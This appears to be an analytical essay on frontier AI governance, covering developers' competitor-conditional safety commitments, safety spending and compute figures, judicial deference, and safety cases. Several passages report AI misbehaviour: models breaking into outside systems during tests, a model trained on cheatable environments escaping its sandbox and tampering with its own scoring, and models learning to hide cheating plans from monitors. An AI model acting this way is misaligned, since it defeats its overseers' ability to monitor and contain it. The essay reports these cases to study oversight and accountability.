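In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause developing and releasing models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that made the risk acceptable. The company had always warned that it might revise its promises if other developers did not make similar ones.

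Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026, making rivals central to it. In the July version, the company separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also makes three promises that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which can fully automate the company's AI research or dramatically speed up progress in AI.

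| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no rival is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed those rivals' safety, and delay until it can |
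| A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these promises covers the most worrying case, a close rival with poor safeguards. If Anthropic went ahead partly because others were already creating similar risks, it would have to publish how its models and safeguards compared with theirs and what it had done to encourage regulation. If the comparison played a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would also have to approve the risk report. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, but it may also choose not to.

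Under OpenAI's shorter clause, announced in April 2025, the company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause drew criticism (Fortune, 2025). In May 2026 OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach, but in August it announced plans to revise it.

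The last condition is weak if the rival has no safeguards, because almost any precaution would then be more protective. The condition about overall risk is more demanding, but OpenAI itself judges whether it is met. The promise to acknowledge the change publicly is probably the most useful, because outsiders can then challenge the change.

Google DeepMind reserved even more freedom in the February 2025 version of its framework, which it has since revised. It presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that whether it adopted the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This condition could apply if rivals merely declined to make similar commitments, whereas OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival releases something dangerous.

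These clauses are company policy and don't bind a court deciding what reasonable care required. Anthropic and OpenAI also use separate documents to explain how they comply with laws such as SB 53.

### Must a careful developer keep pace?

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence others. Amodei adds that leading companies can spread good practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He also believes stopping would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He concedes that staying ahead speeds up the whole field, which is the main danger in his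 strategy.

Critics reply that every developer can use the same argument. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that Anthropic no longer promises to withhold potentially unsafe models if somebody else releases one first, and asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

A calculation supports the critics. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1% chance a year of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster a year is about 4.9%. If one developer stopped, it would fall to about 3.9%, so each company could truthfully say that most of the danger would remain without it. If all five continued for that reason, the chance would stay at 4.9%. The European Court rejected a similar excuse from Switzerland, which had cited its small share of global greenhouse gas emissions.

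A rival's carelessness is a more convincing excuse for weak safeguards against some dangers than against others. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's unguarded model, a developer's own safeguard may prevent few attacks. But a rival's carelessness doesn't make the developer's agents less likely to escape from a test, so it doesn't excuse containing them badly.

A good reason to stay in the race also does not automatically justify dropping a particular safeguard. The developer would have to show that rivals were close, that it would have lost its influence by keeping the safeguard, and that this influence reduces the danger more than dropping the safeguard increases it. If a safeguard would delay a model by two weeks and the nearest rival is three months behind, the argument fails. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its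 mission. If so, a leading developer can accept at least some delay.

Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately decide whether each developer's safety arguments are good enough. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for developers to act together and for governments to change their incentives. In the example of the two developers, a rule that made both wait would remove most of the disadvantage of waiting. Until such a rule exists, a court could reasonably ask a developer that blames its rivals what it did to bring one about. South African judges similarly expect a public body to look for ways round a shortage before relying on it as a defence.

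### Which parts of the tests fit a developer?

| Test | Parts that fit | Parts that do not |
|---|---|---|
| European human rights law | Judging what the developer knew, or should have found out, at the time; asking whether a missing measure had a real prospect of helping | The need for an immediate risk to identified people; latitude based on democratic choice |
| South African review of scarce resources | Demanding details of the shortage and of the whole budget; leaving room to divide the safety budget | Accepting slow progress towards adequate protection |
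| ALARP | Making the developer justify stopping; halting an activity whose risk is intolerable | Relying on established good practice, where none exists yet |
| Negligence | Weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it prevents; ignoring the developer's own lack of money | Treating the industry's custom as sufficient |

The European test requires an immediate risk to identified people, partly to protect harmless people from police detention. A developer that delays or restricts its own product doesn't threaten anyone's liberty, so it needs that limit less. It also usually can't know who would be harmed if its model were misused.

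South Africa's constitution allows the government years to provide housing, but a developer can't ask for the same leeway with a new model, because it can hold the model back until the safeguards are ready. It has a better case for more time when it discovers a weakness in a model that millions of people already use. It might then reasonably fix the most dangerous faults first and take a few more weeks over the rest, provided that it restricts the affected features in the meantime.

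## How much do developers spend on safety, and what do the figures show?

*Rail Commuters* calls for comparing a developer's safety budget with its total resources. The total is easier to find. In the three months to June 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $6.7 billion and an operating loss of $12.3 billion, according to investors' figures that Liu (2026) cites from foreign news reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. It therefore spent about $19 billion, up from $15 billion in the previous quarter.

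Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish a matching total for safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to the risks of AI, a phrase that could mean 5% or 40%. The companies publish partial figures, mostly in announcements about how they responded to security incidents.

### Staff and money

Anthropic released its clearest staffing figure in August 2026, after its models had broken into outside systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in early April. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, some researchers moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning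 to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

If each of the 150 engineers cost $1 million a year, three months of their time would have cost $37.5 million, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue that quarter, which was more than $11.5 billion. The $1 million figure is a guess, and the total leaves out the researchers and the postponed features, which may have cost much more. Anthropic also did not say how many people already worked on safety, or how many of the 150 worked on reliability, which may mean little more than keeping the service running.

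According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees in November to projects such as alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. They came from the teams that train its models and run them efficiently. Anthropic probably gave up more per person than in the earlier move, because these employees would otherwise have been making its models more capable.

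### Computing power

OpenAI gave a more precise figure for computing power in August 2026, when it estimated that its new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much as the inference it monitors (inference means running a model, as opposed to training it). Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. These examine the model's actions and any reasoning they can see. OpenAI will not bill customers for the monitoring, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

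The 20% figure is the overhead on the computing that OpenAI monitors, though eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes it as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster. If a developer has 100,000 chips and monitors the work of 30,000, a 20% overhead takes 6,000 chips, or 6% of the total. OpenAI did not say how much of its computing it monitors, so outsiders can't work out monitoring's share of the total. The figure also leaves out other safety work, such as alignment research and tests for dangerous abilities.

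A restriction on one model may free computing power for others. After the worrying cyberattack results for Astra on 7 August, OpenAI required staff to run that model in more secure research environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the following week, the computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%.

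The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* correctly concludes that OpenAI moved the computing power to other uses rather than leaving it idle. OpenAI had imposed the restriction to contain one possibly dangerous model, and using the spare chips elsewhere did not defeat that purpose. But because OpenAI reused the chips, the restriction reduced its research by less than the 59.2% suggests.

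### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured "to date" to this problem over the next four years.

The words "to date" limited the promise to what OpenAI had secured by the middle of 2023. If its supply grew tenfold, the promised computing would be 2% of the new total. OpenAI did not say whether it would provide the computing evenly over the four years or leave most of it until the end.

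Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never provided the promised 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. The promise's vague wording made it hard to enforce, because OpenAI could say that the rest would come later.

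OpenAI's pledge was for research into controlling future systems. The 2026 figure is the cost of monitoring current ones, so it does not show that OpenAI has now kept its promise.

### Testing time

The time a developer spends testing a model is slightly easier to observe, because outside testers know when they received the model. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given some staff and outside groups only days to test its models, compared with about six months for GPT-4, which it released in 2023. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

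That could be true, since a computer can run tests in an hour that would take a person weeks. But automated tests mostly look for dangers that somebody has already thought of. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. A shorter test period is therefore a good reason to ask whether the developer dropped any tests, but it doesn't prove that it did.

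Developers also spend time on checks during training. Anthropic trains its models on reinforcement learning environments, which are automatically scored tasks. By spring 2026 it was making these environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It flagged over 10% of the environments in use because they had problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could win by cheating, and reinstated them only after they were fixed. That percentage is more informative than the length of the freeze because it gives some idea of what Anthropic gained from the freeze.

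### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A rival three months behind could close almost half the gap in that time.

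The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how far the delay would postpone dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, puts the median at only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments and improving their methods while the large training run is on hold, so they may recover much of the lost time once it starts.

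As an experiment, Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research into more capable models. Amodei proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for every company. Lifland expects both waiting periods to have a larger effect than the late start, if developers keep following them as AI speeds up AI research.

| Measure | Median postponement, as estimated by Lifland |
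|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research | About 2 weeks for AI that fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks for AI that can do nearly all office work |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days | About 2 months for AI that fully automates AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for AI that can do nearly all office work |

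These figures come from a mathematical model, and Lifland describes the estimates for the 60-to-90-day wait as highly uncertain. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They used the same AI Futures Project model, so their result isn't independent confirmation. They explain that a waiting period has a limited effect because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back.

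The AI Futures Project wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible, so it has a reason to stress how little voluntary measures achieve. Still, Lifland calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible". Häggström (2026) is much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, comparing Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he should stop.

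The six-week delay postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, but Amodei mainly wanted the time to improve security and alignment. If the new model would have been easy to steal in November and is very hard to steal in January, the delay was worthwhile. If the protections barely improve, Anthropic will have made a large sacrifice for a small benefit. An outsider would need to know what the company fixed during the six weeks, because the length of the delay shows only what Anthropic was willing to give up.

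### Why a share of spending proves little

Even a complete and honest safety budget would be hard to interpret, because the same work can make a model both safer and more capable. To test the effect of flawed training environments, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which it could cheat. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. Removing such environments is therefore safety work. But customers also prefer a model that solves the task to one that fakes a solution, so an accountant could reasonably count the month-long freeze as spending on either safety or capabilities.

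OpenAI's figures have the same ambiguity. OpenAI reports that most of the computing power Astra used between 20 July and 6 August was for testing safety and security improvements, but these tests were also reinforcement learning runs on one of the company's most capable models.

Each company also decides what to count as safety spending. A developer might spend 2% of its budget on alignment research, 3% on monitoring and 4% on preventing theft of its models. It could report 2% by counting only the research, or 9% by counting everything. Better security protects the public from criminals who might steal a model, but it also protects the company's most valuable trade secret, so the company would have paid for some of it anyway.

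Money spent on safety can also fail to reduce the main risk. Anthropic's large security effort in the spring did not prevent the break-ins it disclosed in July, which happened because an outside organisation's test environment mistakenly had internet access. Anthropic acknowledged that this effort had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". Checking the connection before each test would have cost very little. The company also found a problem that paying for more automated monitors would not have solved. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the monitors' correct warnings, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

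No percentage is right for every developer, because the right amount depends on which useful precautions the developer has not yet taken. One company might spend 3% of its budget on safety and have adopted every precaution worth its cost. Another might spend 15% and still leave its test machines connected to the internet. Under both ALARP and negligence law, the second company would be at fault despite spending five times the share. A third might spend 30% on safety and still have a model too dangerous to release.

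A fall in safety's share of spending can also be harmless. If a developer's total spending grows from $3 billion to $10 billion, a $300 million safety programme falls from 10% of the total to 3%. That may be fine if the programme pays for a set of tests that costs about the same for each new model, but it would be worrying if it pays for monitoring, which should grow with the number of tasks the company's models carry out.

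### Grading policies and practices

Some researchers avoid these problems by judging what companies promise. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a group that studies AI risk management, assessed the published safety frameworks of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They used 65 weighted criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published their reasoning and suggested improvements for every company on every criterion.

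The frameworks' scores ranged from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian company, to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that matched the best of the twelve on each of the 65 criteria would score 54%, three times the median. To illustrate with two criteria, if one company scored 80% for its risk officer and 20% for its audits, and another scored 10% and 60%, they would average 50% and 35% with equal weights. A company that matched the better score on each would average 70%.

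| Area | Median score | Score from matching the best company on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides, and who checks them) | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and deciding which are acceptable | 17% | 39% |

The gap in governance is the most relevant to a developer that says its resources are limited. Appointing a senior risk officer or arranging an internal audit requires little computing power and no scientific breakthrough, yet the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while methods for analysing frontier AI risks may still need to be developed. A lack of knowledge or staff is therefore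 a better excuse for a weak risk estimate than for having nobody in charge of risk.

Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on committing to look for previously unknown risks. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" about serious steps like pausing development. Some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation.

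A company could score highly without taking enough care. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assessed written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, and that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company might take an excellent precaution without mentioning it, or copy a rival's promise without carrying it out. The scoring also involved judgement, and one of the researchers, Siméon Campos, had led the work on the benchmark they used. The scores are a year old and predate Anthropic's rewritten framework.

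The finding about matching the best company is still useful evidence. A developer can hardly call a commitment impractical if a competitor has made it, just as the tug company in *The T.J. Hooper* could not call radios impractical when other tugs had them. And a developer that copied every rival's best commitment would still score only 54%, well short of what the researchers expect from a high-risk business.

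The AI Safety Index covers practices as well as policies. For its winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) sent companies a survey that asked, for example, how employees can report safety concerns and whether the company publishes its whistleblowing policy. A panel of outside experts then graded the companies using the survey answers and public information. The highest grade was a C+, which went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Stelling and colleagues count 33 indicators in six areas in the index, so it is broader than their own study but less detailed on frameworks.

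The index depends heavily on what companies choose to reveal. A company that does careful work in private can get a worse grade than one that does less and publishes it. That may encourage openness, but it makes the grade a poor measure of danger. A single letter also doesn't show which precautions are missing. The experts must decide how far a good whistleblowing policy makes up for poor security. The institute isn't neutral, since it campaigns for stricter rules, including the strict-liability bill. But it publishes the survey answers, so readers can check some of the evidence.

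### What the figures can still reveal

Spending figures are more useful for checking a particular excuse than for deciding whether a developer did enough overall. If a company spending $19 billion a quarter said it couldn't afford a $50 million test, the test would cost less than 0.3% of its quarterly spending, so the company would be choosing not to pay. It might still have a good reason for skipping the test, but it would have to give that reason instead of claiming it lacked the money.

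One developer's spending can also show what is feasible for its rivals. OpenAI accepts an overhead of roughly 20% on the work it monitors, and still releases new models. A competitor with similar resources would struggle to argue that it can't afford such monitoring. It could argue that its own models are less dangerous, or that a cheaper monitor works as well, and an outside expert could check both claims.

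Changes within one company are easier to interpret than differences between companies, if the company keeps its definitions the same. A developer could publish how much computing power it uses each quarter to test models for dangerous abilities, and how many models it tests. If the number of models doubled and the computing power stayed the same, an outsider would know to ask whether the tests had become more efficient or less thorough. OpenAI reports that in mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI computing a day, at the prices customers pay, and it sorts its coding agents' work by type of task. It could probably also estimate how much of this goes to safety.

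Targets for results avoid many of the weaknesses of spending figures. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal system for finding ways round its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. The system had to do at least as well as all the outsiders taking part in the company's bug bounty, which pays people who find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished in October, after a comparison with bounties it had run on its biological weapons safeguards. Anthropic chose the target and judged its own success, so this is not independent proof. But the target specifies what the system must achieve, unlike a promise to spend $20 million on testing.

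The most useful financial record would probably be a list of the safety measures that staff requested and managers refused, with the cost of each and the reason for the refusal. A judge could then compare the cost of each measure with the harm it might have prevented, as both ALARP and the Hand formula require. If Fortune's account is right, OpenAI's list would include the Superalignment team's rejected requests for chips. Developers have little reason to publish such a list, but a court hearing a negligence claim could order a company to hand over the emails and budget requests needed to compile one.

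## How far should a court or regulator defer to a developer's judgement?

If a court obtained a list of the safety measures a developer had rejected, it would still have to decide whether the developer was right to reject them. The developer would probably reply that its engineers had considered each measure and thought it was not worth the resources. The engineers know the model far better than a judge does, but they work for a company that profits from an early release. The outcome may depend on how much weight the judge gives their opinion.

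### Reasons to defer

Safety measures that look obvious to an outsider can backfire. OpenAI's researchers found in 2025 that penalising a model during training whenever its written reasoning reveals a plan to cheat can teach it to hide the plan and go on cheating. A court that required the penalty as an obvious precaution could make the model harder to monitor.

Judges also struggle with choices that affect many people at once, which the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller called "polycentric" problems. His example was a collector who leaves her paintings to two museums in equal shares without saying which museum gets which. If one museum receives the Renoir, it may want the Cézanne more or less than before, so a judge can't settle the dispute one painting at a time. *Dreams and aspirations deferred?* (Majiedt, 2022), a lecture by a judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court, summarises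 Fuller's concern that a ruling on one part of such a dispute can have unforeseen effects on budgets, policies and people who aren't represented in court.

A developer's safety work is partly polycentric, meaning that a decision about one part can affect the others. Suppose a family whose son was harmed by a chatbot persuades a court that the company should have had twenty more researchers working on mental health. The company might move those researchers from the team that studies biological weapons, and no lawyer in the case would represent the people that team protects.

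But Fuller accepted that almost every dispute has some polycentric elements, so the strength of his argument varies. Spending $50,000 to disconnect a test machine from the internet takes almost nothing away from other safety work. To award damages, a court only has to find that one reasonable precaution was missing, and doesn't have to reorganise the company. Fuller's argument is much stronger against a court order on how a developer must divide its staff.

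Deference can also correct for hindsight, because the engineers made their judgement before the accident. This works only if they wrote it down at the time, because hindsight and self-interest both affect any explanation the company gives after being sued.

### Free water in Soweto

A court can defer to a decision and still demand a full explanation of it. O'Regan (2009) did both in *Mazibuko v City of Johannesburg*, a case about the water supply in Phiri, a poor part of Soweto. Households there were charged a flat rate for water, and many did not pay. About three-quarters of the water pumped into Soweto was unaccounted for. The city repaired the pipes and installed prepaid meters. Each plot received 6 kilolitres of free water a month, after which the supply stopped until someone bought credit. Twenty people lived on Lindiwe Mazibuko's plot, so the allowance came to about 10 litres each a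 day.

Lindiwe Mazibuko and four other Johannesburg residents argued that everyone needed 50 litres of water a day. The High Court agreed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal set the figure at 42. South Africa's Constitutional Court unanimously refused to set any figure and upheld the city's policy. Justice O'Regan, writing for the court, reasoned that governments are better placed than courts to investigate social conditions and decide what a budget allows, and that voters can hold them to their promises. The expert witnesses had also disagreed widely about how much water was sufficient.

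The city still had to disclose what information it had considered and how it had reached its decision. It explained that people moved too often for it to count the residents of every plot, and that a larger allowance for everyone would be expensive and would favour plots with few residents. It had also kept revising the policy. Five months after the residents sued, it approved another 4 kilolitres a month for households on its register of the poor. O'Regan wrote that the court might well have found the policy unreasonable if the city had never revised it.

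The International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation, describes the ruling as deferential, and many South African scholars think it was too deferential. Majiedt quotes one of them, Sandra Liebenberg, criticising the court's "superficial analysis of the impact" on Phiri. Critics also argue that a court can't tell whether a government is making reasonable progress towards a right until the court has decided what the right requires.

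The judgment's own figures support the critics. The court relied on the average Johannesburg household of 3.2 people, who would get about 60 litres each a day, but the average plot in Phiri had 8.8 residents, who would get about 23 litres each. Only registered households got the extra water for the poor, and by January 2007 about 118,000 had registered out of at least 500,000 that seemed to qualify.

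The critics' objection applies to AI too. A court needs some idea of what adequate safety would look like, though it doesn't need to prescribe a number of testing hours. Otherwise, a developer might win by producing thousands of pages of documentation and revising its safety framework every few months, even if its models remained dangerous.

### What directors can decide for their shareholders

American company law gives directors even more freedom than *Mazibuko* gave Johannesburg. Under the business judgment rule, courts in Delaware, where many large companies are registered, presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that a decision would benefit the company. Unless someone rebuts that presumption, a judge will not second-guess the decision, even if it proves disastrous. Shareholders generally want directors to take some risks, and they can spread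 their money across many companies and vote directors out.

Directors can lose this protection if they make no serious attempt to monitor a central danger. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no regular schedule for discussing food safety and no procedure requiring managers to report problems, although managers had received several alarming reports. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead, holding that directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's central risks and that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream.

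In 2021 another Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the board did not require regular safety reports from managers. The judge refused to dismiss this part of the case, and the parties settled for $237.5 million. Neither case reached a trial, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

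A frontier developer's board would be in a similar position if it received no regular reports on its models' dangerous abilities. But the exception is narrow, because shareholders must show bad faith, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. Directors who read a safety report every month would probably be protected even if they chose the faster release every time.

The business judgment rule limits only claims made on behalf of the company or its shareholders, so it gives the company no defence against a negligence claim by an injured third party. This distinction makes sense because shareholders gain from successful risks and can sell their shares, while a patient in a hospital disabled by a cyberattack never agreed to the risks the developer's directors took.

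### Reasons to demand evidence

A developer controls most of the evidence of how careful it has been. It chooses which tests to run, who sees the results and how to describe them to the public. It also benefits from optimism about risk, because a delay costs it money immediately, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. Suppose a month's delay would cost a company $300 million, and its engineers' estimates of the chance of a serious accident range from 1% to 5%. The company could settle on 1% without anyone lying, if its managers questioned the higher estimates more closely than the lower ones.

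Anthropic's reports on the risks of automating AI research have had problems of this kind, although the company invited METR to review them. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the relevant part of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report cited a survey about the use of AI models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

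In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

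The public statement may have been true, but it left out doubts that readers needed to know. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this risk. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones.

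### A culture of justification

A court can demand good evidence without making the decision itself. Etienne Mureinik, a South African legal scholar, described how in a 1994 article on the country's first bill of rights. He wanted to replace apartheid's culture of authority, in which officials expected obedience, with a "culture of justification", in which anyone who exercises power must give good reasons for what they do. Under his approach, a judge checks that the decision-maker considered the serious objections and alternatives, had plausible reasons for rejecting them, and reached a conclusion that follows from the evidence. The judge doesn't ask which option would have been best.

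Suppose two developers each decide not to pay $3 million for an outside test of whether a model can help make biological weapons. The first developer's staff compared the test with two others and found that it would mostly repeat them. They recorded one researcher's objection and answered it, then spent the money on protecting the model from theft. The second developer's only record is an email saying there was no time before the launch. A judge could accept the first developer's decision even if she would have bought the test herself. She would have no reason to defer to the second developer, because nobody there seems to have exercised any judgement.

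A missing record would not automatically make the second developer liable for negligence. The claimant would still have to show that a reasonable company would have run the test, though the email would help them do so. A regulator could go further and make it an offence not to keep proper records. Under *Rail Commuters*, South African public bodies already have to give details if they plead a lack of resources.

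A company with good lawyers can produce plausible reasons for almost any decision, so a judge has to examine the record of how the company decided. That record should date from before the decision and include the arguments of those who disagreed. If several engineers asked for more time and the record doesn't mention their requests, the company left out something important.

Mureinik's approach also needs a limit on the risks a developer may accept. Accepting a 5% chance of killing a million people would be unreasonable however carefully the developer documented its reasons. ALARP and negligence law set such a limit by comparing the harm with the cost of preventing it.

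### Safety cases

Engineers in several dangerous industries justify their decisions with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes it for AI developers. Reviewers should assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. The developer therefore gets credit for its expertise only if it can explain its reasoning.

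In a simple example of a safety case, the developer sets itself a target, such as a chance below 1 in 10 million a year that the model will cause an event killing at least 1,000 people. It then argues that the model is not capable enough to cause such an event, and supports this with its own tests, expert opinion and reports from outside testers. The argument applies only to one version of the model and one way of releasing it. It includes a margin for improvements users might make later, and the developer has to write a new safety case once that margin is used up.

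Buhl and colleagues say that a safety case must show that a developer followed its own safety framework and explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about whether OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for that model. In a safety case, OpenAI would have had to explain why a model with strong hacking abilities was safe without those safeguards, whatever the framework required.

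The usual criticism of safety cases is that they turn into paperwork. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the safety case's writers had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the work as a box-ticking exercise. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely approve what a company has already decided to do.

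They think AI developers are at risk of this because most proposed safety cases for AI concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. Such a case may amount to saying that the developer tested the model and found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers test their engines too, but the engines are safe mainly because of the engineers' design decisions. A better safety case for AI would begin before training. It might record why the developer kept certain documents in the training data, or chose a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

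Feakins and colleagues also discuss an objection from Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. He has a point, because someone whose job is to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't. Some AI researchers would therefore add a "risk case", which argues that the model is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's defence ministry, among others, considered risk cases and rejected them. Even so, paying an opponent to find flaws seems worthwhile when the developer stands to earn billions from a release.

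There is little empirical evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge, although most people who work with them think they are effective. Their effectiveness depends heavily on the reviewer, and a safety case may give the public false confidence if the regulator has neither the staff to check the argument nor the power to reject it.

### When the best evidence is secret

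A reviewer may see evidence that the public can't. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. The staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

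METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It guessed that AI itself caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

The public cannot properly check the conclusions of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

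Anthropic's explanation for the redactions is credible. If it has found a way to improve models twice as fast, publishing the details would help its rivals and might make the field more dangerous. But a company that wanted to hide embarrassing evidence could give the same explanation, and readers could not tell the difference. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have reached a different conclusion from it.

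Anthropic said that human research, not help from AI, explained a sudden improvement in its Mythos Preview model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company's admission that its most direct evidence for this was also what it was "least able to substantiate publicly".

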